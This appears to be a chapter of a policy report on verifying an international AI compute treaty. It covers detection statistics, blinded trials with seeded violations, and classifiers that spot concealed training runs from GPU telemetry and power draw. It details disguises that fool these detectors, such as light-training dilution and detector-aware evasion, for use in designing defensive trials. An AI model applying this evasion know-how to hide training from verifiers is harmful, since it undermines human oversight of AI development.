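Algorithmic progress is how fast the computation needed for a given level of capability falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it at about threefold a year for training, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

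The table shows what these rates would mean for a host that hides a tenth of the invented site and wants a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly progress | FLOP needed after one year | Days on a tenth of the site | FLOP needed after two years | Days on a tenth of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 145 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 72 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 |
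| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 0.1 |

It is hard to believe the sixtyfold rate could last long, since after two years the run would take about two hours. But even with threefold progress, after one year a verifier that needs 60 days for the response has to reach a finding by day 36 instead of day 229. After two years it has no time at all, and the run is also far below the declared threshold, so the host isn't breaking the rule.

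Threefold algorithmic progress also gives a patient host a reason to delay. A run started today on a twentieth of the site takes 579 days. If the host waits six months for better algorithms, the run takes 334 days and ends about two months sooner, and the verifier has eight fewer months to notice it. A deadline of 519 days for the smallest hidden cluster is therefore too long.

Thresholds may become outdated more slowly for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, so frontier developers benefited far more than smaller ones. If that's right, dividing the threshold by three every year exaggerates how soon a small hidden cluster becomes dangerous. The paper also suggests that limits on computation, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress, in which case the agreement would help its threshold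 last longer.

#### Reinforcement learning and inference

The other half of the objection, besides algorithmic progress, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. An agreement must specify whether those operations count towards the 10^26, because otherwise a host could leave a large part of its run out of the total.

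Inference after training raises a similar problem. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the hypothesis that inference can substitute for training, so that a model with half the training computation performs equally well with twice the inference computation. If that holds, a host could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, declare nothing, and make up the difference by running it for longer. Negotiators can't just write a conversion rate between training and inference into the treaty, because *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formula for how performance grows with either reinforcement learning or inference.

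Barnett suggests that if dangerous inference takes a lot of computation, it may be feasible only on large clusters that the verifier already monitors. That helps if the verifier can check what the inference is being used for, but a detector that only distinguishes training from inference would pass the work as harmless.

#### Lowering the threshold, or testing the model

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the threshold on a schedule. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, which 5,000 accelerators could reach in 64 days. More companies would then have to declare their runs, and the verifier would have to watch smaller clusters. Barnett warns that the threshold cannot keep falling forever, because compute-based rules would probably fail if a single consumer GPU were enough to train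 a dangerous model. He would therefore also restrict some research into better algorithms.

Whether the threshold needs to fall depends on the agreement's purpose. If the parties want to keep a particular capability out of reach, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If they only want to watch the most advanced models, it could even rise, because the physical computation used in training is growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it grows 4.5-fold a year. Baker and colleagues think that preventing a fixed capability indefinitely probably isn't feasible. They suggest using verification to oversee the newest capabilities while governments prepare defences.

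The organisers of a trial don't have to settle this. They can seed the trial with runs of 10^26, 3 × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP and report a detection probability and a time to result for each, so that the figures are still usable if the parties lower the threshold.

Another reply is to tie the rule to what a model can do. Shavit gives the example of a rule that a model trained with more than a certain amount of computation must not exceed a set score on chosen tests. This addresses the danger more directly, but inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists. They would still need to find the hidden training run by its computation, then obtain and test the model within the same deadline.

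## How is the probability of detection estimated?

Organisers can estimate the probability of detection by measuring how often a single check identifies a violation, then calculating the chance that a whole programme of checks would find one. A trial can rarely measure this probability directly, because that would require staging many complete hidden runs, and at the invented site even a run on every accelerator takes 29 days.

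### From one check to many

Suppose the host uses some of its accelerators for hidden training and the inspectors check accelerators they pick at random. Call the share of accelerators in violation f, and the chance that a check recognises one of them s. A single check finds the violation with probability fs, because the inspectors have to pick one of the right accelerators and also recognise what it is doing. The check fails with probability 1 − fs. If the checks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − fs)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

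P = 1 − (1 − fs)^n

If the host hides 5% of the site and the check is perfect, inspectors need 59 checks for a 95% chance of detection. If the check detects only half of the violations it encounters, they need 119.

| Share of site hidden | Accelerators | Checks for 95%, if s = 100% | If s = 50% | If s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 14 | 29 | 149 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
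| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 119 | 598 |

The size of the site hardly affects the probability of detection. Fifty-nine checks would work equally well at a site with a million accelerators, as long as the host hid 5% of them.

The IAEA uses a different formula for the same problem, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing every defect. If inspectors check n of the N items, each defect escapes selection with probability 1 − n/N, so all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula. For the invented site, with 5,000 defects and β = 5%, it gives 60 checks, one more than the first formula.

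Both formulas are approximations. Krieger and Burr explain this for the IAEA's version in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The differences show up at small sites. With 100 items and five defects, the exact answer is 45 checks and the IAEA's formula gives 46. The first formula still gives 59, because it doesn't account for inspectors never checking the same item twice.

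The IAEA's basic formula also leaves out s, since it treats measurement error as negligible. The IAEA warns in its glossary that inspectors may therefore achieve a lower detection probability than they planned for. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding a hidden twentieth of the site would plan 45 checks. If their check recognises only half of the violations, their chance is 68%.

A host can also lower s by raising f. Instead of training full-time on 5,000 accelerators, it could train for a tenth of the time on 50,000, which gives the same amount of computation. The share in violation rises to 50%, but each violation is harder to recognise. If a check recognised this diluted training only 1% of the time, inspectors would need 598 checks instead of 59. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem when a state takes a little material from each of many containers. *Some Sample-Size Considerations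 in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) discusses how to choose sample sizes so that detection depends only on the total amount falsified, however it is spread. To do the same for AI, a verifier would need to know s at several levels of dilution, and a trial is the obvious place to measure it.

### Shavit's plan for sampling chips

The best worked-out sampling scheme for AI is Shavit's. Chips would save copies of the model at random moments, and their firmware (built-in control software) would log a hash of each copy, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it. Inspectors would later pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the host owns. They would check each chip's serial number, read its logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the host would have to produce a record of the training that led to that copy.

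Shavit's formula is the same as the one above, with s as the chance that a chip used in the hidden run has logged a copy. If a chip logs a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it logs at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Finding a hidden run that uses a twentieth of the site's chips with 95% probability then takes 62 checks, compared with 59 if every chip used in the run had logged one.

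His examples include a host with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would need to sample about 60 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the invented threshold. They would need to sample 771 a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and about 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Halving a compute threshold therefore roughly doubles the number of chips inspectors must sample.

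Sixty chips a year is a small number, but the estimate depends on several assumptions about the logs. The host must be unable to predict when a chip will save a copy, because otherwise the host could load a harmless model just beforehand. The chip must also run approved firmware. Shavit notes that a chipmaker working with the host could sign a version with a way to turn logging off.

The hardest assumption to defend is that inspectors will notice tampering. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its built-in protections, and he relies on inspectors to spot the damage. If a host disables logging, s is the chance that an inspector notices the tampering, and no formula gives its value. Organisers could measure it by mixing altered chips in with normal ones. If inspectors recognised 60% of the altered chips, they would need to check 99 chips for a 95%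 chance of detecting tampering that affected one chip in twenty.

The register also has to be complete. If the host trains on chips that aren't on it, f is zero for the chips the inspectors sample, and no number of checks will detect the training. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state actively conceals its facilities, others cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. The upper end of that range is as large as the whole invented site. Shavit's proposal would also have to exempt some declared chips for now, because there is no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

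Finally, a logged copy is useful only if the host can't fake a training record for it. Shavit leaves this problem to future research. Other researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method for checking such records.

### What 20 out of 20 proves

The organisers of a trial choose f and n, but they have to estimate s from a limited number of seeded violations. If the inspectors find all 20 seeded violations, their true detection rate may still be below 100%. Inspectors with a true rate of 86% would find all 20 about one time in twenty, so the 95% lower bound is about 86%.

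To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%, the inspectors need 59 successes in a row, because a rate of 95% would produce such a run just under 5% of the time (0.95^59). If they miss one, they need 92 successes out of 93. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives manufacturers a round number for a stricter standard. If 300 parts in a row pass a test, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail.

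The organisers should account for this uncertainty in the sampling plan. After 20 successes out of 20, a cautious verifier would assume that s is 86% and plan 69 checks, rather than 59, to find a hidden twentieth.

These bounds hold only if the tests are independent. Kimpson's 188 detections out of 188 would give a lower bound of 98.4%, but all 188 tests used one small model on one chip on one day. Whatever made the first violation easy to detect probably made the others easy too. Fifty-nine violations spread over different chips, models, days and ways of hiding would be better evidence than 188 similar ones.

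Computer simulation can't replace these tests. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) simulates the same nuclear inspection many times and reports the average detection probability with its standard error. Simulating more inspections shrinks the standard error but doesn't improve the estimate of s used as an input. Simulation is more useful for showing how detection changes with the size of a violation. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers from the IAEA and American laboratories, does this for diversions from zero to two significant quantities. An AI version could cover hidden runs from zero to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

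### Designing a trial with seeded violations

Even a trial with many seeded violations can give a misleading detection rate if the inspectors can guess where or when to look. Blinding means keeping the locations and times of the violations from them. The staff who escort the inspectors shouldn't know these either, since a nervous escort can reveal the right rack without speaking. Whoever judges whether an ambiguous report counts as a detection also shouldn't know them.

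The inspectors also shouldn't know how many violations to expect. In FT-34, the 1967 warhead test, every batch contained eight fakes. An inspector who discovered this in the first batch could have used it in the next three. It is better to let a computer draw the number of violations and their starting times at random, and to tell the inspectors only that there may be none. If they know there is exactly one a week, they can relax once they find it, and they may become too suspicious late in the week if they haven't.

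An inspector could detect every violation by reporting one every week, so the trial needs control periods in which the host does only permitted work and the inspectors look just as hard. These periods should include unusual but permitted events, such as restarts, sensor faults and newly installed models. Otherwise the inspectors may learn only to notice that something has changed. The control periods also provide the data to estimate the false-alarm rate.

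The seeded violations should include disguised ones. When Kimpson spoiled his monitor's alarm threshold so that the monitor missed one form of hidden training, the monitor still flagged more than 99.66% of undisguised training. A trial with only undisguised violations would have given this monitor a nearly perfect score.

#### Why the scoring rules come first

Kimpson's test day included 192 episodes of hidden training, but he left out four because the recording cut them short. That is reasonable, but counting them as misses would have reduced the lower bound from 98.4% to about 95%. An organiser who makes such decisions after seeing the results can move the bound by several points without doing anything obviously dishonest.

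The definition of a detection matters even more. Kimpson counted an episode as detected if the alarm was on at any time between its first training step and five seconds after its end. In one of his tests of a faulty set-up, the monitor had learned only one kind of permitted work, and its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began, so the rule would have counted at least those 164 as detections, even though they had not set off the alarm. Kimpson reports the problem and classes the set-up as a failure.

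Before the trial starts, the organisers should write down what counts as a detection, the deadline, how to treat interrupted tests and who settles disputes. They should also set the alarm threshold using separate data, as Kimpson did with recordings from a different day.

It also helps if someone other than the method's developer writes the test. Lucid Computing, a startup, works with a government-funded research institute in Europe, where an independent red team sets the test plan. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company promises not to review the plan in advance, and the publication rules cover negative findings too. Amodo reports that the testbed uses racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. These are the developers' own accounts, and the published results will be better evidence of how well the arrangement works.

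### When the host chooses where to hide

Random sampling is a good defence against a host that chooses which accelerators to use. If the inspectors draw from the whole site and the host can't predict the draw, it runs the same risk whichever 5,000 accelerators it uses. But the host can undermine the independence of the checks in other ways.

A site's operator could hide the training in whole servers. Suppose each server holds eight accelerators, and the inspectors save time by opening eight servers and checking every accelerator inside. If a server used for hidden training has all its accelerators in violation, these 64 checks amount to only eight independent draws. When the training occupies a twentieth of the site, the inspectors' chance of finding it is 34%, compared with 96% for 64 independent draws.

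The host can also choose when to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, while the other player counts the visits and decides when to commit a violation. Suppose the agreement allows three visits a year, in three months chosen at random, and a violation leaves no trace once it ends. If the host picks a month in advance, it has a 25% chance of being inspected that month. It can avoid this risk by waiting until the third visit is over. In three years out of four, it will then have at least one full month left, which is long enough for a 29-day run on the whole invented site.

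The inspectors could instead decide each month separately, with a 25% chance of a visit, so that the host can't use past visits to predict the next one. But they would then make no visits in about 3% of years. Unpredictability is a standard answer to such conflicts. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that at least one side has to randomise because the two sides' interests clash. Shavit's logs also help, because the evidence stays on the chip after the run ends.

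The most serious problem is that the host can choose how to hide. The value s = 50% might mean that every check has an even chance of success, or that inspectors always recognise one disguise and never recognise another. If a twentieth is hidden and inspectors make 119 checks, the chance of detection is 95% in the first case. In the second, a host who picks a disguise by tossing a coin has a 50% chance of escaping, and a host who knows which disguise works will always escape. Such a difference between disguises is plausible, since Kimpson cites a classifier with 98% accuracy that detected only 43% of training under one disguise it hadn't learned.

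Cankaya assumes that the host wants to stay hidden, which gives the verifier an advantage because the host must evade every check. But he also points out that a state could build a copy of the verification system and practise in secret until it had an attack that worked reliably. The detection rate for its practice attacks would then be a poor guide to the chance of detecting the one it finally used.

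#### Paying someone to win

To learn about such a host, the organisers can hire an opposing team and pay it for violations that the inspectors miss. The detection rate then depends on which methods the team chooses. Suppose there are ten ways to hide training, and inspectors always catch nine and never the tenth. If the organisers use each method equally often, the detection rate is 90%. A paid team will look for the tenth method and then use only that, so the rate will fall towards zero. The time and money the team needed to find the tenth method is a more useful result.

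The organisers should give the team a copy of the monitoring system to practise on and count only the attempts it then makes at the real site. If the team earns money for each success and loses nothing when caught, it may make dozens of attempts that are unlikely to succeed, which would inflate the detection rate. The team would behave more like a state if it won the prize only by staying hidden for the whole trial.

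The result of a trial should include the resources available to the team that tried to evade detection. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise in which a National Security Agency team attacked American networks using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. If a team limited in this way succeeds, a better-equipped opponent could probably succeed too. If the team in an AI trial fails, the organisers might report that six engineers with $2 million and four months found no way to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP. That would be much more informative than reporting "100% detection".

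Even a well-paid opposing team works within limits that willing partners have agreed on. The partners probably won't let it bribe inspectors, threaten potential whistleblowers or alter chips at the factory, but a determined cheat might do all three. And if a government doesn't reveal its best methods of cheating, none of the seeded violations will resemble them. The trial therefore can't show how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat, or how likely a state is to cheat. Fifty-nine detections out of 59 would support a claim of a 95% probability of detection only for the kinds of cheating that the partners were willing to stage.

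## How well can concealed training be recognised from physical signals?

An accelerator's power draw rises and falls in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one to answer questions. A verifier can use that pattern to tell the two apart without reading the model or its data, which researchers call workload classification. In 2026 two teams measured the accuracy of this method and then tried to fool their own detectors. Each team classified about 97 or 98% of its recordings correctly overall, but some disguises fooled the detectors much more often than those figures suggest.

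### Why training leaves a trace

Each step of training has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the accelerator computes how each weight contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights, and then the cycle starts again. Inference consists only of forward passes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training a model on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. A verifier can't use this difference to detect training unless it knows how much text the accelerator processed, because training on a third of the text uses about as much energy as running the model on all of it.

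Training is much easier to recognise from changes in power draw over time than from average load. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power draw falls briefly and then recovers. Some inference, however, works a chip as hard as training does. In a test of 286 kinds of non-training work on one accelerator, 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range for training. Processing long prompts came especially close to training.

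### Nine built-in counters

In that test, Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) tried to recognise training from nine counters built into Nvidia chips. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

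The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centers. In 867 recordings the chip was training a model, and the researchers had disguised the training in 421 of these. The other recordings covered inference, idle chips and other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers fitted a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings by their resemblance to labelled examples.

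The classifier was right about 98.2% of the 30-second windows. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Because each window can trigger a false alarm, a large site could still produce many of them. The test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included most of the disguised ones, although Rahman and Tajdari present it as a test on undisguised work. The classifier therefore probably learned from examples of the same disguises.

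Results carried over poorly from consumer chips to data-center chips. A classifier fitted to a single consumer chip model was often less than 50% accurate on a data-center model, while one fitted to a single data-center model was more than 90% accurate on another. When the researchers fitted a classifier to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate in every test.

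Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the weak transfer is irrelevant to governance, since a regulator can collect data from many chips. That's reasonable for chips a regulator can buy. But their tests covered only Nvidia chips, and a state might train on domestic accelerators that the verifier has never had access to. A pilot should include at least one chip that the detector's designers have not worked with.

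### Unfamiliar disguises

In each of five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and then refitted the classifier to recognise them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. Once fitted to a disguise, the classifier recognised it every time, but a host that wants to cheat won't supply examples in advance.

They therefore also ran held-out tests, in which they fitted the classifier to ordinary work and all but one family of disguises, then measured how often it recognised the family left out. The table gives the averages for each family, grouped by broad type.

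| Broad type of disguise | Families | Detected before fitting to any disguise | Detected when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip is | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combinations | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Involving several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
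| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average held-out detection rate is 92.2% over all 20 families of disguise, and 95.2% without the two designed with knowledge of the classifier. But a host that can test the disguises first will pick the one with a 43% detection rate. Adding more easy disguises to the study would raise the average without making that host easier to catch.

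Suppose the host hides training on a twentieth of the invented site's accelerators, and inspectors check accelerators at random. If a check detects the training on 92% of the accelerators running it, inspectors need 64 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, but if the detection rate is 43%, they need 138. Both numbers may be too low, because they assume that each check has an independent chance of success, and a disguise that works on one chip may well work on thousands of identical ones.

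A held-out test also can't cover every unfamiliar disguise. The same researchers designed all 20 families, and some are closely related. The researchers used only ordinary AI software and did not test an evader who writes lower-level code for the chips.

#### When the host knows the detector

A trial should normally assume that the evader knows how the detector's classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario", giving the example of a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier. But under an agreement between rivals, the evader may not need to steal it, because the host will probably insist on examining whatever the verifier installs in its building, and each side will want to check that the other's detector is fair.

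If so, even the 43% detection rate may be too optimistic, because the researchers measured it after refitting the classifier to other disguises of this type. The most successful disguise escaped detection 94% of the time against the version of the classifier that the evader had studied. At a 6% detection rate, inspectors would need almost 1,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding concealed training that made up a twentieth of what they checked.

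Whether 6% or 43% is closer to the truth depends on which side adapts last. If the verifier keeps its recordings, it can reanalyse them with a better classifier months later, while a long training run is still under way. If the agreement fixes the detector's design for years, the host has the advantage. A trial should therefore include a round in which the evaders adapt to the final detector and the verifier can't respond.

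### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured only the current, about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks.

Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The optimizer update contributed most to distinguishing training from the other work. Nearly all of the signal's power lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper, slower instrument might work nearly as well.

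The inference in these recordings consisted only of reading prompts. A chatbot also writes its answer piece by piece, which loads the chip differently, so we can't infer from the 97% how the classifier would perform on a normal chatbot service.

The researchers then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises on all 17 models. For four of the models, they also reported how much each disguise slowed training, measured in text processed per second. Detection rates are given as 95% intervals. The last column applies the loss of speed to the invented site, where an undisguised run of 10^26 FLOP on a tenth of the accelerators takes 289 days.

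| Broad type of disguise | Detected before fitting to any disguise | Detected when held out | Training speed lost | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 100% | 100% | 28–56% | 402–655 |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% | 475–496 |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% | 558–661 |
| Dilution with light training | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% | 437–943 |

The disguise that Rahman and Tajdari found hardest to detect was based on light training, which changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. Light training is useful for adapting an existing model, but it restricts what the host can change, so 943 days of it would not produce the same model as 289 days of full training. The detectors therefore did worst on training that may be of limited use for building a new frontier model. This weakness would matter more if the host already had a strong model and wanted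 to adapt it secretly.

Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of this disguise to 98–100% by adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. They designed the rule after seeing the disguise succeed, so this isn't a held-out result. They also set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the recordings they used to choose it, but it did cause some on recordings they had kept aside. Someone else now needs to try to evade the rule.

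### What the disguise costs the host

The loss of speed matters because it makes the training easier to find. A disguise that halves the speed, for example, makes the host either train for twice as long, which gives inspectors more chances to find the run, or use twice as many accelerators, which makes inspectors more likely to pick one that is training.

For random checks, this gives a simple test of whether a disguise is worth using. Let s be the chance that a check recognises undisguised training, s′ the chance that it recognises disguised training, and p the share of speed the disguise costs. If the undisguised run would occupy a share f of the site, the disguised run needs f/(1 − p) to finish on time. The chance that a random check finds the violation changes from fs to fs′/(1 − p), so the disguise helps the host only if

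s′/(1 − p) < s

If inspectors always recognise undisguised training, a disguise that slows training by 69% is worthwhile only if it pushes the detection rate below 31%, while one that slows it by 34% only has to push the rate below 66%. Fragmentation, throttling and ordinary dilution would have made the host easier to catch, because they slowed training and the classifier still recognised at least 99% of them in held-out tests.

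Dilution with light training might have helped concealment. If the misses are independent, though, inspectors could still find a concealed run by making more checks. At the low end of both ranges, with 48% detection and a 34% loss of speed, they would need 40 random checks instead of 29 to find a run that would otherwise occupy a tenth of the site.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that disguises would be uneconomic at the scale of frontier training, but they didn't measure how much the disguises slow training. A disguise with a 6% detection rate would help the host unless it reduced training speed by more than 94%. A government may also accept a disguise that a company would find uneconomic. And if the host dilutes training with inference that its customers would have paid for anyway, it loses less than the drop in training speed suggests.

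### Who controls the reading?

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the counter readings are genuine. The host's software reads the counters, so a host that controls the machine could invent the numbers or replay an old recording of permitted work. To prevent this, the verifier would need a protected way to read the counters, a signature on the data, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that such protected read-outs and monitoring firmware do not exist yet.

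The counters are more trustworthy when the suspect is a cloud customer, who rents the chips but doesn't control the underlying machine. An honest cloud provider could read the counters and report suspicious customers. This could help with domestic regulation, but it fails if the provider is working with the suspected state.

An external probe does not rely on the host's software, but the verifier has to get into the building, attach the probe and make sure nobody interferes with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous monitoring on site. Kimpson, who used similar equipment, points out that their type of probe also misses the current that the accelerator draws through its circuit-board slot.

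A verifier could check GPU counters against a separate power meter. Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters on a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug at the wall. For undisguised work, the two agreed well on changes in power. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work so hard that the machine drew 180–230 watts more than the GPU counters recorded, compared with 68–80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter on the whole server would register this extra load. A pilot could test whether a host can disguise training in both signals at once.

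### Later tests

Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings from an H200. The version they fitted to disguised work detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged every window of permitted prompt-reading as training. The version they fitted only to undisguised work flagged 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but it missed one of the three hidden runs completely.

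This is not a clean replication, because Kimpson used a different sampling rate, different filtering and a much smaller model. It still suggests that making a classifier more sensitive to disguised training may also make it flag more honest work. A pilot should measure detection and false alarm rates again each time someone refits the classifier.

Kimpson's own monitor learns only from permitted work, so it needs no examples of training. It follows a proposal by Scher and Thiergart to compare a chip's activity with approved signatures, such as a named model running on a stated number of chips. An alarm therefore indicates undeclared work, not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. Signatures also drift from day to day. When Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one day's recording, the monitor flagged 29% of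 the same kind of inference on other days.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a small study from 2026, takes the opposite approach and checks whether a workload resembles known training. A detector fitted to power readings from training Llama models also recognised the training of Qwen models. This kind of check could therefore confirm a host's claim that it is training a language model, but it would be a poor way to search for every kind of training, because training an image-recognition model looked quite different.

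All these experiments are small. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Neither team lists reinforcement learning, in which much of the computation is inference, among its ordinary training runs. Some evidence comes from larger systems. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud that showed systematic differences in power use between training and inference, but these were made for energy planning, and nobody was trying to hide training. Kimpson cites a companion study in which a detector found training hidden within declared inference, using simulated power readings for a whole data center.

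### Early warning or supplement?

People who work on verification disagree about how much to rely on classification. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to check total computation, and some readers take them to regard classification as a coarse supplement to stronger methods. Others think an early-warning system should rely mainly on classification, because cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data and a result of "possibly training" only has to justify a closer look.

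Recognising training from physical signals can reasonably be called coarse. Even a perfect classifier can't tell whether training is the run the host declared or a secret one, how large the finished run will be, or whether a model passed its safety tests. If the host has declared training on half of the site, detecting training on those chips doesn't show whether they are being used for the declared run.

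But measuring the amount of computation from power alone is also difficult, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could miss as a result. On Nvidia A100s, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, including a rerun of the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

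Even that would leave some room for concealed training at the invented site. If the hidden operations counted fully towards the threshold, 5.9% of the site's peak capacity would reach 10^26 FLOP in 196 days. Both figures are upper limits that a real host might not be able to reach. They still weaken the case for relying on power accounting instead of classification, since each method leaves a gap that the other might help to close.

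The disagreement is partly about what inspectors should do when there is no alarm. An early-warning system can tolerate some false alarms if someone is available to investigate them, but an inspector who stays away because the classifier raised no alarm is relying on its miss rate. The evidence on miss rates is the weakest, especially against a host that knows the detector. Classification looks useful now for deciding where inspectors should go first, but it isn't yet good enough to justify skipping a site.

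### Reporting the results of a pilot

For each disguise, a pilot should report both the detection rate and how much the disguise slows training, because either number alone can be misleading. In the invented figures below, inspectors always recognise undisguised training.

| Disguise | Detection rate | Training speed lost | Chance per random check, relative to undisguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
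| A | 40% | 70% | 133% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| C | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Disguise A has the lowest detection rate, but it slows training so much that the host would be better off not hiding it. The verifier should worry about disguise B instead. An average detection rate of 65% would not show this.

The organisers should measure how much each disguise slows training, compared with undisguised training of the same model on the same chips. If the disguise changes the kind of training, they should also compare the finished models, since text processed per second doesn't show how much a model has improved. For each disguise, they should state whether the detector's designers had seen it before, what the evaders knew about the detector, and how many runs, chips and models the detection rate is based on. They should also report how often the same version of the detector flagged permitted work,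 so that nobody can raise the detection rate unnoticed by setting the detector to flag more work of every kind.

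## How would a trial test recomputation, network monitoring and cryptographic proofs?

A verifier may be able to tell from a chip's power draw that the chip is training, but not which model it is training or whether the host declared the run. To find out, the verifier has to check the computation itself. It can record everything that enters and leaves the cluster and recompute a random part of that record, or ask the host for a mathematical proof that a result came from a stated model. By November 2026 researchers had produced such proofs for outputs of large models on real hardware, but the full recomputation system was still a design.

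### Recording everything and recomputing a sample

The most detailed design is Cankaya's working paper of June 2026. It relies on hashes, the short codes that Shavit's scheme also uses to log copies of a model. The host can't find different data with the same hash later, so once the verifier has the hash, the host has committed itself to the data without showing it. At the invented site, a chatbot request would go through these steps:

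1. The request enters a group of servers, called a pod, through a cable with a network tap, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies all the traffic, including file transfers and maintenance sessions, and doesn't know which bytes belong to the request.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. The host and the verifier both receive the hashes, and the host checks that the tap sent nothing else.
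3. The host keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the job behind each stretch of hashes.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the host to explain them.
5. The host loads the original data into a sealed computer room inside its own data center, with the settings that a rerun requires.
6. The host, the verifier and a third party each have a computer in the room. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and decides whether the agreement permits it.
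7. If the computers agree, both sides receive a short verdict. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the challenged hashes.

The host fails outright if it can't produce data that match a hash. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied, recorded a wrong setting or had a technical fault. If the computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room until someone has investigated. A trial should count these outcomes separately, because some are much stronger evidence of cheating than others.

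For inference, Cankaya would put taps around pods of a few hundred accelerators. A pod of 250 would need about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a host could hide a large run only by linking many pods. The data they exchange would then pass through the taps. Declared training is harder to monitor. The verifier would have to either put the taps around the whole training cluster and leave the traffic inside it unmonitored, or tap the much faster links between chips. We would therefore learn little about monitoring a training cluster from a successful pilot on inference pods.

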